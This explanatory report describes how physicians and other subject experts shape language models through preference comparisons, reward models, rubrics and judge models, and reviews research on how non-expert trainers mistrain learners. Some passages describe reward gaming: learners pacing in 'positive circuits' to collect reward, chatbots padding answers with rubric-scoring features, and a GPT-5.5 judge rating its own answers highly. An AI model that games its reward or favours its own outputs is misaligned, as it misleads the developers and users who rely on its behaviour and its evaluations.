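# Training AI systems with subject experts who have no AI expertise

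## How a subject expert's judgement reaches an AI model

Developers, the technical teams that build AI models, now train them partly on the judgement of subject experts. These are doctors, lawyers, designers, bankers and scientists who know their own field well but know little or nothing about how a model learns. The experts write example answers, compare or grade the model's answers, and help set the grading standards. The developer uses this material to change the model. An older practice, still in use, relies on ordinary raters, who are paid to judge answers by the developer's written instructions and have no special subject knowledge.

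OpenAI (2026), the maker of ChatGPT, reported in January that more than 260 licensed physicians had reviewed over 600,000 of its models' answers in two years. By June the count had passed 700,000, with a physician reviewing a new answer every few minutes, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). The physicians check whether each answer is accurate, clear, complete and suitably cautious, and they note what it leaves out.

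Suppose a man writes that his chest feels tight whenever he climbs the stairs, and asks which antacid to buy. Answer A warns him that the cause may be his heart and tells him to get medical help now. Answer B is friendly and well organised, but recommends an antacid. The physician marks A as better. After training on many thousands of such marks, the model becomes more likely to tell someone with similar symptoms to get medical help, even when no physician has read that person's message.

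In its January announcement, OpenAI said the physicians' feedback "directly informed model training". In June the company described a different use, in which the feedback becomes rubrics, or lists of weighted criteria for judging an answer, and researchers measure new models against them. OpenAI did not explain in either announcement how much of the improvement came from training on the marks and how much from using them to find faults. However, researchers have described the general method publicly in enough detail to follow a mark from the physician to the model.

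### Two kinds of knowledge

The physician's mark draws on medical training, which is needed to notice that answer B leaves out the essential point. Nothing in B's wording looks wrong, and a rater without that training could easily choose it for its tone.

The physician's mark records which answer was better but not why, so medical training does not help the physician see what the model will learn from it. If A was also longer than B, and longer answers won most of the other comparisons, the model may learn to write long answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists this length bias among the unexpected difficulties of the method. Spotting it requires knowing which features of an answer occur together in the data and how the training procedure uses a mark. A developer may know a lot about how models learn and still be unable to tell which of the two answers is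 dangerous.

In *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates*, Chen, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) surveyed how developers turn experts' feedback into changes to a model. They point out that an expert can give useful feedback without knowing anything about the model or its training. A radiologist can label individual X-ray scans or tell the developer in general terms which region of a scan matters. The developer then has to convert this feedback into a change to the training data, to the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) or to the parameters (the numbers inside the model that training adjusts).

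That conversion leaves the developer a good deal of freedom. In one example from Chen and colleagues' survey, a public official asks that a project's chance of funding rise with population size. The developer could add or remove data points, add a penalty for models that violate the rule, or search only among models that satisfy it. These are technically different changes, and the official has no easy way to tell which one the developer made. The survey covers only models that learn from labelled examples. Training a chatbot involves more steps between the expert and the finished model, so the developer's choices have more chances to shape how the expert's judgement affects it.

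### The training pipeline

Training a language model begins with pretraining. The developer runs a vast amount of text, mostly from the web, through the model and adjusts its parameters so that it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) more accurately. The pretrained model writes fluently and contains a great deal of information, but it is trained to continue text and does not reliably answer questions. In Lambert's example, a model given "What is the capital of France?" may produce more questions about capitals.

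Fine-tuning on written examples comes next. The developer collects prompts paired with good answers and trains the model on them with the same next-token objective, usually computing the loss only on the answer's tokens. A physician can contribute by writing the ideal reply to the man with the tight chest. The model learns to produce text like that reply, but it gets no information about worse replies or how they fall short.

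In a preference comparison, the fine-tuned model generates two or more answers to one prompt, and a person picks the best. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. Developers usually build the reward model from the fine-tuned language model, replacing the last layer with one that outputs a single number for a prompt and answer together.

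A formula known as the Bradley–Terry model connects these numbers to human choices. If the reward model gives answer A the score $r_A$ and answer B the score $r_B$, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Only the difference between the scores affects the predicted probability, so adding ten to both doesn't change it. If an untrained reward model scores the friendly antacid answer at 2 and the warning at 1, the predicted probability that the physician prefers the warning is 1/(1 + e), or about 27%. The physician does prefer the warning. Training adjusts the model to reduce −log P, where P is the probability it gave to the choice the person actually made. Here −log P is 1.31, and it would be 0.31 if the scores were reversed. Reducing it raises the warning's score and lowers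 the antacid answer's. If further training brings the warning to 3 and the antacid answer to 1, the predicted probability rises to 88%.

The formula assumes that every choice is a noisy measurement of quality on a single scale. The standard version gives a tired rater's slip the same weight as a cardiologist's considered judgement.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model generates answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Because the scores only approximate what people want, developers also penalise the model for moving far from its starting point. They maximise

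$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

Here $r(x, y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the answers of the model in training, $\pi$, differ from those of the fine-tuned model it started from, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The developer chooses $\beta$, and a larger value keeps $\pi$ closer to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

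This whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In its basic form, the final step trains the model using the reward model's predictions of how the physician would judge its answers. The physician has never seen these answers, and nobody reads them during this step.

### From expert systems to human feedback

Attempts to put experts' knowledge into machines are much older than language models. Expert systems, which flourished in the 1980s, stored this knowledge as facts and rules, which an inference engine applied to each case. Getting the rules out of experts was so slow that researchers called the problem the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Much of what a good clinician knows is tacit, meaning that she can act on it without being able to put it into words. *What Makes An Expert?* (Díaz and Smith, 2024) lists other obstacles, including the cost of experts'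 time, developers' need to learn the field, and the gap between what an expert can articulate and what a system can use. It also cites the anthropologist Diana Forsythe, who observed and interviewed the builders of expert systems and found that they treated knowledge as a set of rules valid everywhere and commonly consulted one expert or a handful.

Machine learning made it possible to learn from experts who could not state their rules, since they could often still recognise a good case. In interactive machine learning, which grew as a research area in the 2000s, a person corrects a model's output, the model updates, and the person corrects it again. Lambert names TAMER, a method in which people scored an agent's actions as it learned, as one of the earliest methods closely related to modern RLHF. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare short clips of a program playing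 Atari games, and trained a reward model on their choices. Researchers applied the approach to language models from 2019, and OpenAI said when it announced ChatGPT that it had used the approach to train it. Capturing expert judgement remained difficult. In the 112 machine-learning papers that Díaz and Smith reviewed, developers tended to use experts for textbook knowledge, for instance by having them label data, and often did not define what made someone an expert.

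### The 2022 recipe and what has changed

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the method that much later work builds on. They used it at OpenAI to turn GPT-3, a pretrained model, into InstructGPT. Their trainers were about 40 contractors whom OpenAI found on the freelance site Upwork and through the data company Scale AI. OpenAI tested how well candidates recognised potentially harmful content and how sensitive they were to the preferences of different groups, and did not consider professional knowledge in the screening. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, a survey of what six model-building projects have published about their methods, adds that the screening relied mainly on how far candidates agreed with OpenAI's own staff.

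OpenAI wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered the contractors' questions in a shared chat room. It asked them to prioritise helpfulness to the user when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. The demonstrations covered about 13,000 prompts and the comparisons 33,000. Reinforcement learning used a further 31,000 prompts, without human labels.

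In each comparison task, a contractor ranked four to nine answers, which gave the developer 6 to 36 pairs. The contractors also scored each answer from 1 to 7 and flagged faults such as harmful advice or invented facts. OpenAI used these scores and flags in its evaluations, but Chalkidis found no mention of any special use of them in training the reward model, which learned from the pairs. In its early research, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, similarly asked raters how strongly they preferred one answer, then discarded the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight. A trainer may therefore record a lot of information that never reaches the model.

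The contractors preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and they even preferred a version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. A separate group of raters who had produced no training data had similar preferences, so the model had not merely learned the tastes of the people who trained it. But these raters came from the same vendors and worked on the same kind of task. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the procedure captured the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and the researchers themselves. For the man with the tight chest, such a model would reproduce what people like the contractors, following OpenAI's instructions, considered a good answer.

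Developers have since come to rely less heavily on ordinary raters' comparisons. Lambert describes Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe from 2024, which began with around a million example answers, most of them generated by other models. It then used around a million preference pairs and finished with a short round of reinforcement learning on about 10,000 tasks that a program could check, such as mathematics problems with known solutions. Such tasks require neither a reward model nor a rater. The Chinese company DeepSeek then made automatically checked problems the centre of training for its reasoning model R1. Some developers now train specialised versions of a model for different domains and merge their skills into a single model. Kimi K3, for instance, combines nine such versions. Merging adds another stage between an expert's contribution and the product people use.

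Most of a doctor's or lawyer's work can't be checked against an answer key. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the now common alternative, in which a judge model, itself a language model, checks an answer against each criterion of a rubric, and the developer combines the verdicts into a reward. An expert can write the rubric, or the expert's judgement can be used to test rubrics from another source. *Rubricon* (2026), for instance, used automatically generated rubrics to reward training on 1,204 health prompts, and expert-written rubrics to test the results on 500 held-out prompts. The same judge model scored both, so a systematic error in its scoring could carry over from the training into the test.

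It is hard for outsiders to establish how widely the leading companies use each method. Chalkidis found that OpenAI's reports on GPT-4 and its successors give no further details on how the company selects and prepares its raters. InstructGPT remains among the best-described cases of commercial practice, which is one reason its 2022 method still features so prominently in the literature.

### Three roles for an expert

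Judging outputs is the role closest to ordinary rating. The expert reads the model's outputs and compares them, scores them or marks their faults. The developer decides which outputs the expert sees and how the expert's judgements are used.

An expert may also write the prompts on which the model trains, ideal answers to them, or the criteria for grading. This has a wider effect than a single verdict, since one criterion can apply to thousands of answers. It is also harder for the expert, who has to put into words what a judge of outputs only needs to recognise. Tacit knowledge is therefore a problem here, as it was for the builders of expert systems.

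OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a project involving more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners. Some rated the safety of answers from different models or analysed them in detail, some wrote ideal responses, and some gave general guidance on the approach. OpenAI largely set the standard itself. It wrote detailed guides to desired and undesired behaviour, asked outside experts to review its definitions and policies, and used the guides both to train the model and to track its performance. In difficult conversations about mental health, clinicians then found 39% fewer undesired responses from the new model than from the earlier GPT-4o. Because the two models differed in many other ways, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the clinicians' work.

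The rarest role is steering the training directly, by choosing what goes into the data, how much each part counts, or what the parameters should be. Chen and colleagues describe experts doing this with a generalised additive model, a simple model that predicts by adding up separate curves, one for each input. The experts looked at the curves on a screen and reshaped the ones that made no sense to them. A doctor can read a curve that relates age to risk, but none of a language model's billions of parameters corresponds to anything a doctor would recognise. The nearest equivalents to adjusting a curve are changing the mix of training data, the weight of each reward or the strength of the penalty $\beta$. Setting these requires knowledge of how models learn, and none of the tasks that OpenAI lists for its clinicians includes it.

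Experts sometimes make a more basic objection, that no model should be used in the setting at all. Chen and colleagues take this objection seriously but set it aside, because no change to the data, loss function or parameters would answer it.

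## Deciding whether subject experts are needed

Training a model does not always require subject experts, even where a model is appropriate. A developer can get judgements from four sources: subject experts, ordinary raters, judge models, and automatic checks such as software tests or formal proofs. It usually makes sense to use the cheapest source that can detect the faults that matter.

An automatic check could confirm that an answer to the man with the tight chest is under 200 words, but not that it is medically safe. An ordinary rater would notice rudeness or an ignored question, but might still prefer the friendly advice about antacids. A judge model would probably catch the missing warning, particularly if its criteria covered urgent symptoms. A physician would catch it without being prompted, and might also notice a danger nobody had thought to include in the criteria.

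Where an automatic check exists, human grading rarely works better. *You Could Be Next* (Josh Dzieza, 2026), a report for The Verge and New York Magazine, describes how progress from human grading seemed to level off in most fields but not in software engineering. A computer can test whether code runs, so a model can improve by trial and error. Financial analysis and advertising copy have no such test. In mathematics, a proof checker can confirm that each step follows from the last, but a person still has to make sure the theorem is the intended one.

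Experts cost much more than ordinary raters. According to Dzieza, Mercor, a company that recruits people to produce training data, paid $21 an hour for tagging videos in 2025 and later paid $16. *The AI Training Rate Card*, a survey of advertised pay by the job board AITraining.jobs, found that median pay for law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents ranged from $24 to $300 an hour, depending on the platform, in the four weeks to 4 December 2026.

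| Source | What it can detect | What it costs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject experts | Factual errors, dangerous omissions and poor professional judgement, including faults nobody listed in advance | About $24 to $300 an hour in law, medicine and finance | They are scarce and slow, disagree with one another, and may know little outside their own specialty |
| Ordinary raters | Rudeness, confusing wording and ignored instructions; what non-specialists like | $16 to $21 an hour on one large project | They miss errors that take training to see, and may reward tone instead |
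| Judge models | Whether an answer meets stated criteria; many factual errors | Computing time, plus experts' time to test the judge | They may favour their own answers or share the mistakes of the model in training |
| Automatic checks | Whether code runs, a number matches or a proof's steps follow | Little per check, but someone has to build the test | Most professional work has no such test, and an answer can pass and still be wrong in ways the test does not cover |

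### Comparing judgements of the same outputs

Experts are worth paying for only if their judgements differ from cheaper judgements in ways that affect the result. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 test this by collecting judgements of the same outputs from different sources.

The widest gap between experts and ordinary raters comes from a study of news summaries. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, reanalysed ratings of 1,600 summaries, written by 16 systems from 100 articles. Three experts and five ordinary raters had scored every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Narayanan added a judge model's scores and measured their correlation with each group's average, where 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation was between 0.43 and 0.61 for the experts,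 and between 0.03 and 0.07 for the ordinary raters.

The ordinary raters largely agreed with one another (one rater's scores correlated with the average of the other four at more than 0.6), but they were responding to something other than the quality the experts saw. The article being summarized explained 11 to 16% of the variation in their scores, while the system that wrote the summary explained about 1%, no more than chance would produce. For the experts, the system explained 18 to 34%. A reward model trained on the ordinary raters' scores would have learned almost nothing about what made one system's summaries better than another's. Making the judge model 64 times larger raised its average correlation with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55 but left its correlation with the ordinary raters near zero.

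Part of the gap may come from differences in the scoring procedure. The experts scored in two rounds and saw each other's first scores before the second, while the ordinary raters scored once and alone. The ratings also date from 2021. Narayanan concludes only that the two groups are not interchangeable, and leaves open which was right.

*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) describes a similar pattern for two newer judge models, which agreed with experts far better than ordinary raters did on coherence, consistency and relevance. On fluency, both the judge models and the ordinary raters agreed with the experts less than chance would predict. The judge models gave much lower fluency scores than the experts. A difference in level like this reduces alpha, the measure of agreement used here, but would not affect a correlation. It is a problem for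 a developer who sets a pass mark, but not for one who only needs to know which of two summaries reads better.

In medicine, replacing experts with judge models changed how AI products ranked. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 practising US physicians compare pairs of answers to 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence, a clinical AI tool. The answers came from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. Physicians judged answers to questions from their own specialty, without knowing which system had written each one. The three general-purpose models then judged the same pairs.

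Physicians and judge models generally agreed that OpenEvidence was best, but they ordered the other three systems differently. On a scale from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (identical order), the average rank correlation with the physicians was 0.47 for Gemini, 0.27 for Claude and −0.20 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 rated its own answers highly, while the physicians placed it last on all five qualities they judged. Pooling the three judge models did not solve the problem, as the correlation was still only −0.07. These figures are rough because, with four systems, swapping one pair changes the correlation for one quality by 0.33. Still, a developer who relied on GPT-5.5 as the judge would have badly misread how physicians saw that model.

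OpenEvidence generated and emailed the surveys, and about half of the physicians had accounts with it. Physicians without accounts also preferred OpenEvidence, but by a smaller margin. The physicians tended to rate longer answers higher, as ordinary raters often do. Every system came out ahead on accuracy when its answer was the longer one. Longer answers may have been more accurate, but physicians typically spent only about two minutes on a comparison, and people with medical training can still be impressed by detail.

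Expertise also mattered in emotional support, where many people might consider themselves competent. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two clinically trained experts, a pool of lay people and two judge models rated how far replies soothed, reframed or endorsed. The experts' agreement, measured by kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.80 for soothing but only 0.40 for endorsing. The judge models agreed with the experts' average at 0.63 to 0.72. Averaging smooths out each expert's quirks, which makes agreement easier, so the judge models did not necessarily outdo the experts. The lay raters agreed with one another at 0.08 to 0.27 on a related measure. That may partly reflect real differences in what people find comforting, but a single lay rating is a poor guide to the standard the clinicians were applying.

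Judge models have sometimes agreed with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. In *PRBench* (2025), two experts and several judge models decided whether answers to 101 professional tasks met rubric criteria. Kappa was 0.61 between GPT-4.1 and the experts, and 0.59 between the experts themselves. The rubrics already contained much of the expertise, and the judge only had to apply it. *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (2026) compared a judge model with three experts for each of several online communities on 200 examples. The judge matched the experts' majority choice about 78% of the time.

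In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas. GPT-6 Astra's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the experts' scores, compared with 0.57 between the experts and 0.43 for a weaker judge, Qwen3.8-27B. Astra fell short of the experts only on soundness, which the experts agreed on least. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared ten pairs of AI-written research reports, and GPT-5.5 matched 68% of individual experts' choices. Two experts matched each other only 58% of the time, when chance would give about 50%, so doing as well as an expert is a low standard on a task like this.

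These results support using a strong judge model for most of the grading once someone has written down what to look for. They are weaker evidence that a judge will catch rare, serious errors. A judge could agree with physicians on nearly every answer about a cough or a rash and still miss most of the answers that overlook a heart attack, and its average agreement would hardly change.

There is now less reason to hire more non-expert raters. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of whether AI assistants support people's control over their own decisions, 468 workers from the research platform Prolific rated 900 responses. OpenAI's o3 agreed with their average at an alpha of 0.58, while individual workers agreed with the average of the others at 0.32. o3 was therefore a better guide to the workers' typical opinion than one more worker would have been. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*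 (2025) adds that existing reward models already outperform non-expert raters in many cases, so only the best annotations still improve them.

However, some ordinary raters are much better than others, and finding them can be cheaper than hiring experts. *REALM* (2026) presents a training method that estimates each rater's reliability instead of treating all labels alike. On three datasets where raters' skill varied widely, the method beat the alternatives in every comparison, by up to 7.7 percentage points. On one of these, half of the raters did barely better than chance, but the method still reached 93.5% accuracy, close to the 96.3% achieved by training on the reference labels. On a fourth dataset, labelled by trained raters of similar skill, it made no difference.

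### What makes someone an expert

Whom a developer should recruit depends partly on how it will use their judgements. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes raters who extend the developer's own judgement, raters whose judgements are evidence about some fact, and raters who have the authority to decide how a model should behave. OpenAI's 2022 contractors were the first kind, since the company screened them for agreement with its own staff. DeepMind treated judgements as evidence when it asked raters whether an answer broke a rule such as "Do not offer financial advice". A cardiologist's judgement is good evidence about whether a tight chest needs urgent care, but it carries no special authority on how blunt a chatbot should be with frightened people.

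Researchers have often been vague about whom they count as an expert. Of the 112 machine-learning papers that Díaz and Smith reviewed, 51 gave no explicit criteria, and for 29 they could not infer any. In one paper, the "experts in biology" were three graduate students and an undergraduate. Papers that defined expertise usually did so by education, certification or profession, and less often by years of work, such as a decade spent maintaining machines. Researchers rarely sought people whose knowledge came from personal experience. Yet a patient who has lived with heart failure for years may see at once that some advice is impossible to follow, which a cardiologist could miss.

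Commercial platforms define "expert" in a similar way. In *I Work in Hollywood*, a Wired account of working as an AI trainer, Ruth Fowler (2026) describes an expert as someone who usually has a higher degree and significant experience in their field. Mercor's applicants talk to an AI interviewer, and one told Dzieza that it asked specific questions about her résumé. An interview like this can establish that someone is a physician, but not that they will notice a missing warning in a well-written answer.

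A developer can test for that by giving candidates cases with settled answers, including pleasant replies that leave out something serious. The cases have to resemble the real task. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on annotation (labelling, judging or writing data for AI) and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on such projects. Some of these researchers stressed that unrepresentative reference answers will systematically fail to reveal problems.

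Agreement between candidates is not enough, because people can share the same misunderstanding. It also helps to show each candidate some of the same cases again later and see whether their verdicts change. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of more than 80,000 papers on language technology, of which only 56 reported such a check. Before committing to a large project, the developer can also give the same cases to ordinary raters and a judge model. If they catch the serious omissions as reliably as the physicians do, the physicians' time is better used elsewhere.

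### The market for expert judgement in 2026

Most of these experts reach developers through middlemen. Mercor, founded in 2023, says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, and Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 people with degrees, Dzieza reports. Surge AI advertises Supreme Court litigators and McKinsey principals. Experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which cites Bloomberg's reporting.

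Experts on these platforms write answers, grade them and check one another's work. On some projects, they have to write "stumpers", tasks that the client's model fails. On others, teams of bankers or consultants spend days inventing the emails, slides and forecasts of a fictional company, and a second team uses them to write tasks the model cannot do.

PYMNTS lists offers of $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers. A few contractors make far more, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). Pay for the same field also varies by platform. The median advertised rate for medicine and nursing was $180 an hour at Handshake AI and $37 at Invisible, according to AITraining.jobs. These hourly rates are a poor guide to yearly income because the work is so irregular.

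The work is irregular partly because of how developers build models. People across the industry described to Dzieza a pattern in which a developer finds, for example, that its model is weak at chemistry and orders data from a company such as Mercor, which recruits chemists. After the chemists produce a batch, work stops while the developer trains the model on it and checks the effect. The developer may then order more, ask for organic chemists only, switch to another supplier or cancel. One Mercor worker's project paused two days after she joined and ended a few days later. In November 2025, Mercor closed a video-tagging project for Meta that had employed about 5,000 people, then invited them to do the same job for 24% less. Mercor replied that project work can pause or end at any time as clients' needs change. In a passage that Longreads reprinted, Fowler counts seven projects on four platforms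 that hired and dismissed her between February and April 2026.

Trainers usually do not know whose model they are training. Managers refer to "the client" and give projects code names. Contracts forbid workers who discover the client's identity from telling anyone, including colleagues.

### How working conditions affect the feedback

Nearly every Mercor worker Dzieza interviewed said that projects grew more demanding over time while deadlines tightened and pay fell. One of them, a retail expert, had to write tasks that a model would fail, and her target time per task fell from eight hours to three and a half. She asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to make her prompts harder, then used another chatbot to make the result sound human. Data companies forbid this and say they need monitoring software partly to prevent it, but she switched the software off. According to Futurism, a Mercor spokeswoman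 told the Wall Street Journal that some contractors had used AI to rate a model's outputs. These accounts show that some experts use AI to do this work, but not how often.

A rating written by a chatbot looks like any other expert rating in the data, so the developer pays for a physician's judgement and unknowingly receives a judge model's. If the chatbot also overlooks the man's heart, training will reinforce the mistake that the physician was meant to catch. Harvey and colleagues class this as a problem of identity, because the wrong kind of annotator has produced the label, even if the label looks plausible. Checking agreement between experts may not reveal the problem, since experts who consult the same chatbot could agree closely.

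Secrecy also makes instructions ambiguous. An answer about chest pain should read differently for a patient and for an emergency doctor, so a physician who doesn't know which of them will read it has to guess how to write it. Harvey and colleagues distinguish this ambiguity from error, where annotators fail to follow clear instructions. Retraining or replacing people can reduce errors, but only better instructions will fix ambiguity. Harvey and colleagues cite research in which managers treated all low agreement among annotators as error, then rejected the work and refused to pay for it.

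Being able to ask researchers questions directly appears to help. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) compared two groups of annotators over about a year. Both created long test conversations in which an assistant had to base its answers on documents. One group worked inside IBM and talked directly to the researchers. The other worked for an outside service, and an intermediary relayed all instructions, questions and feedback. The inside group spent more time on the task and produced better conversations, but fewer of them and with less variety. The researchers paid the inside group by the hour and the outside group by the task, so the differences can't be attributed to direct contact alone.

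When Mercor moved the Meta workers to the cheaper project, it removed their help and support channels, and no team leads were there to answer questions. A client can stay anonymous and still tell a physician what the ratings are for, who will read the answers, and whom to ask about an unclear case.

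## Mistakes people make when they do not know how the system learns

A physician who knows what the ratings are for can still teach a model the wrong thing. The physician may give a high rating as praise, as a hint about what to do next or as a comment on progress, but the training procedure treats every rating the same way. Researchers have mostly studied this mismatch in game characters, robots and image classifiers, where one person can do all the teaching and see the result within an hour. Training a language model is slower and involves many more people, so these studies are better evidence of how a mistake works than of how often it happens in commercial training.

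### Giving reward as encouragement

*Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Trainers dragged the mouse up for a positive reward or down for a negative one, at any strength between −1 and 1. They could also click on an object to attach a reward to it. They could not give Sophie orders, and their pay depended on how much of the cake Sophie could finish without them.

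Seventeen of the 18 trainers succeeded, although they did not use reward in the way the algorithm assumed. Sophie learned by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much reward will follow each action in each situation. It credits every reward to what the robot has just done. On average, 69.8% of the trainers' rewards were positive. Most trainers already favoured positive rewards in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie behaved correctly. Some told the researchers they believed it would learn better that way. Others may have given up on negative rewards because Sophie did not visibly react to them. Sophie could not be encouraged, so a positive reward after a bad move only made that move more likely.

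Fifteen trainers also rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf. They apparently meant "pick this up next", but the algorithm credited the reward to whatever Sophie had done last. The instructions had clearly described these messages as feedback. The participants' mean rating of their own experience with machine learning was 3.7 out of 7, which the researchers considered above average.

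In a follow-up also called *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) gave trainers a separate way to guide the robot's next action and found that several measures of learning improved significantly. A later version added a button just for encouragement, and trainers then used the evaluation channel less often to encourage the robot.

### A learner that profits from never finishing

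Generous reward does more damage when the learner adds it up over time. Suppose a trainer wants a robot to walk to a door five steps away. The trainer gives +1 for each step towards the door and, not wanting to be harsh, only −0.5 for each step away. Walking straight to the door earns 5 and ends the task. Forty steps of pacing back and forth earn 20 × 1 − 20 × 0.5 = 10. Although the trainer rewarded every right step and penalised every wrong one, a learner that maximises total reward will pace for as long as it can, because each pair of steps adds half a point.

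Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, described the "positive circuits" problem. A circuit is a series of actions that ends where it began. Because people give more positive reward than negative, many circuits yield more positive reward than negative, while reaching the goal ends the reward. The system may therefore learn to repeat a circuit instead of reaching the goal.

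One remedy is to make distant reward count for less. The developer chooses a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and the learner multiplies a reward that lies $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$. When the robot is one step from the door, finishing earns 1. Stepping back first costs 0.5, after which two steps towards the door earn 1 each, so the detour is worth

$$-0.5 + \gamma + \gamma^2$$

With γ = 0.9 the detour is worth 1.21, so the robot turns back, and it will do the same the next time it gets that close. With γ = 0.75 the detour is worth 0.81, and the robot walks to the door. The robot switches from one behaviour to the other at about γ = 0.82. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and the robot always steps forward.

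*Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) reports that developers who program the reward themselves rarely set the discount factor, γ, below 0.9. Developers who let people supply the reward had generally chosen lower values, including 0.75 for Sophie, but before this paper nobody had pointed out the pattern or explained why lower values worked.

Knox and Stone's earlier system, TAMER, sets γ to 0. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), they describe a learner that builds a model of the reward the trainer would give for each action in each situation, then takes the action with the highest predicted reward. Whenever the trainer responds, the learner compares the reward with its prediction and adjusts the model. It changes nothing when the trainer is silent, because the trainer may have stopped watching. Because people take a moment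 to react, it can also spread each reward over the last few actions.

The method assumes that the trainer has already considered where an action will lead, so the learner doesn't need to look ahead. In *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), a learner trained this way to play Tetris cleared more than 50 lines on average by its third game, about ten times faster than the best programs that learned without a human trainer.

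When a learner ignores future reward (γ = 0), the trainer has to look ahead for it. A single reward for reaching the door would teach the robot nothing about the four steps before it, so the trainer has to reward each step. The robot would then learn which steps earn approval but not that the goal is to reach the door, and it could not plan a route around a table put in its way. In their 2014 experiments, Knox and Stone found that counting future reward helped learners gain this higher-level understanding of a task.

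They also found that removing the task's ending lets the learner count future reward with less risk of pacing. If the robot returns to its starting place each time it reaches the door and keeps going, it earns 1 point per step by walking to the door and only 0.25 by pacing. This change reduced the problem in their studies and sometimes solved it. But the problem returned when the learner mostly updated its estimates for situations close to its current one, as learners in large, realistic tasks often have to.

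A chatbot that receives one reward for a whole answer cannot collect extra reward by repeating a step along the way, but it can still learn to include things that earn points without helping the reader. This can happen, for instance, when a rubric gives a set number of points for each feature an answer contains.

### Judging progress instead of the action

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested whether trainers raise their standards as a learner improves, as Knox and Stone had suspected in 2009. The researchers asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones, and told each worker that their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at this. For the first two rounds, each dog behaved as described. In the third, every dog took the same "alright" route, which avoided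 the green squares but was not the shortest.

The first step of the third round was therefore the same for everyone, but trainers rated it differently depending on how their dog had behaved earlier. On a scale from −50 to 50, they gave it an average of 9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good, though the last two did not differ reliably. Trainers were rewarding improvement, so a learner like TAMER, which treats each reward as a measurement against a fixed standard, would receive contradictory feedback about the same step.

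MacGlashan and colleagues argued that this kind of feedback resembles a quantity called the advantage:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the total reward to expect if the learner takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then behaves as usual, and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the total reward to expect if it behaves as usual from $s$ onward. Suppose the bad dog's usual route is worth 2, the alright dog's 6 and the good dog's 8. Taking the alright dog's route has an advantage of +4 for the bad dog, 0 for the alright dog and −2 for the good dog. This matches the experiment only roughly, since people punished the alright dog for taking its usual route, which has an advantage of 0.

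Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), treats feedback as an advantage. Praise makes the recent action more likely and criticism makes it less likely, in proportion to the strength of the feedback, while silence leaves the behaviour unchanged. The trainer can therefore praise a clumsy improvement, say nothing once it becomes routine and criticise it later without pushing the learner in the wrong direction. MacGlashan and colleagues showed that if the feedback follows the advantage, COACH converges to a local optimum, a behaviour that no small change would improve.

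*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to deep neural networks. However, Shah, Halpern and colleagues found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) that COACH can learn poor behaviour under three plausible kinds of feedback, including the kind it was designed for. They proved that a modified version converges for all three.

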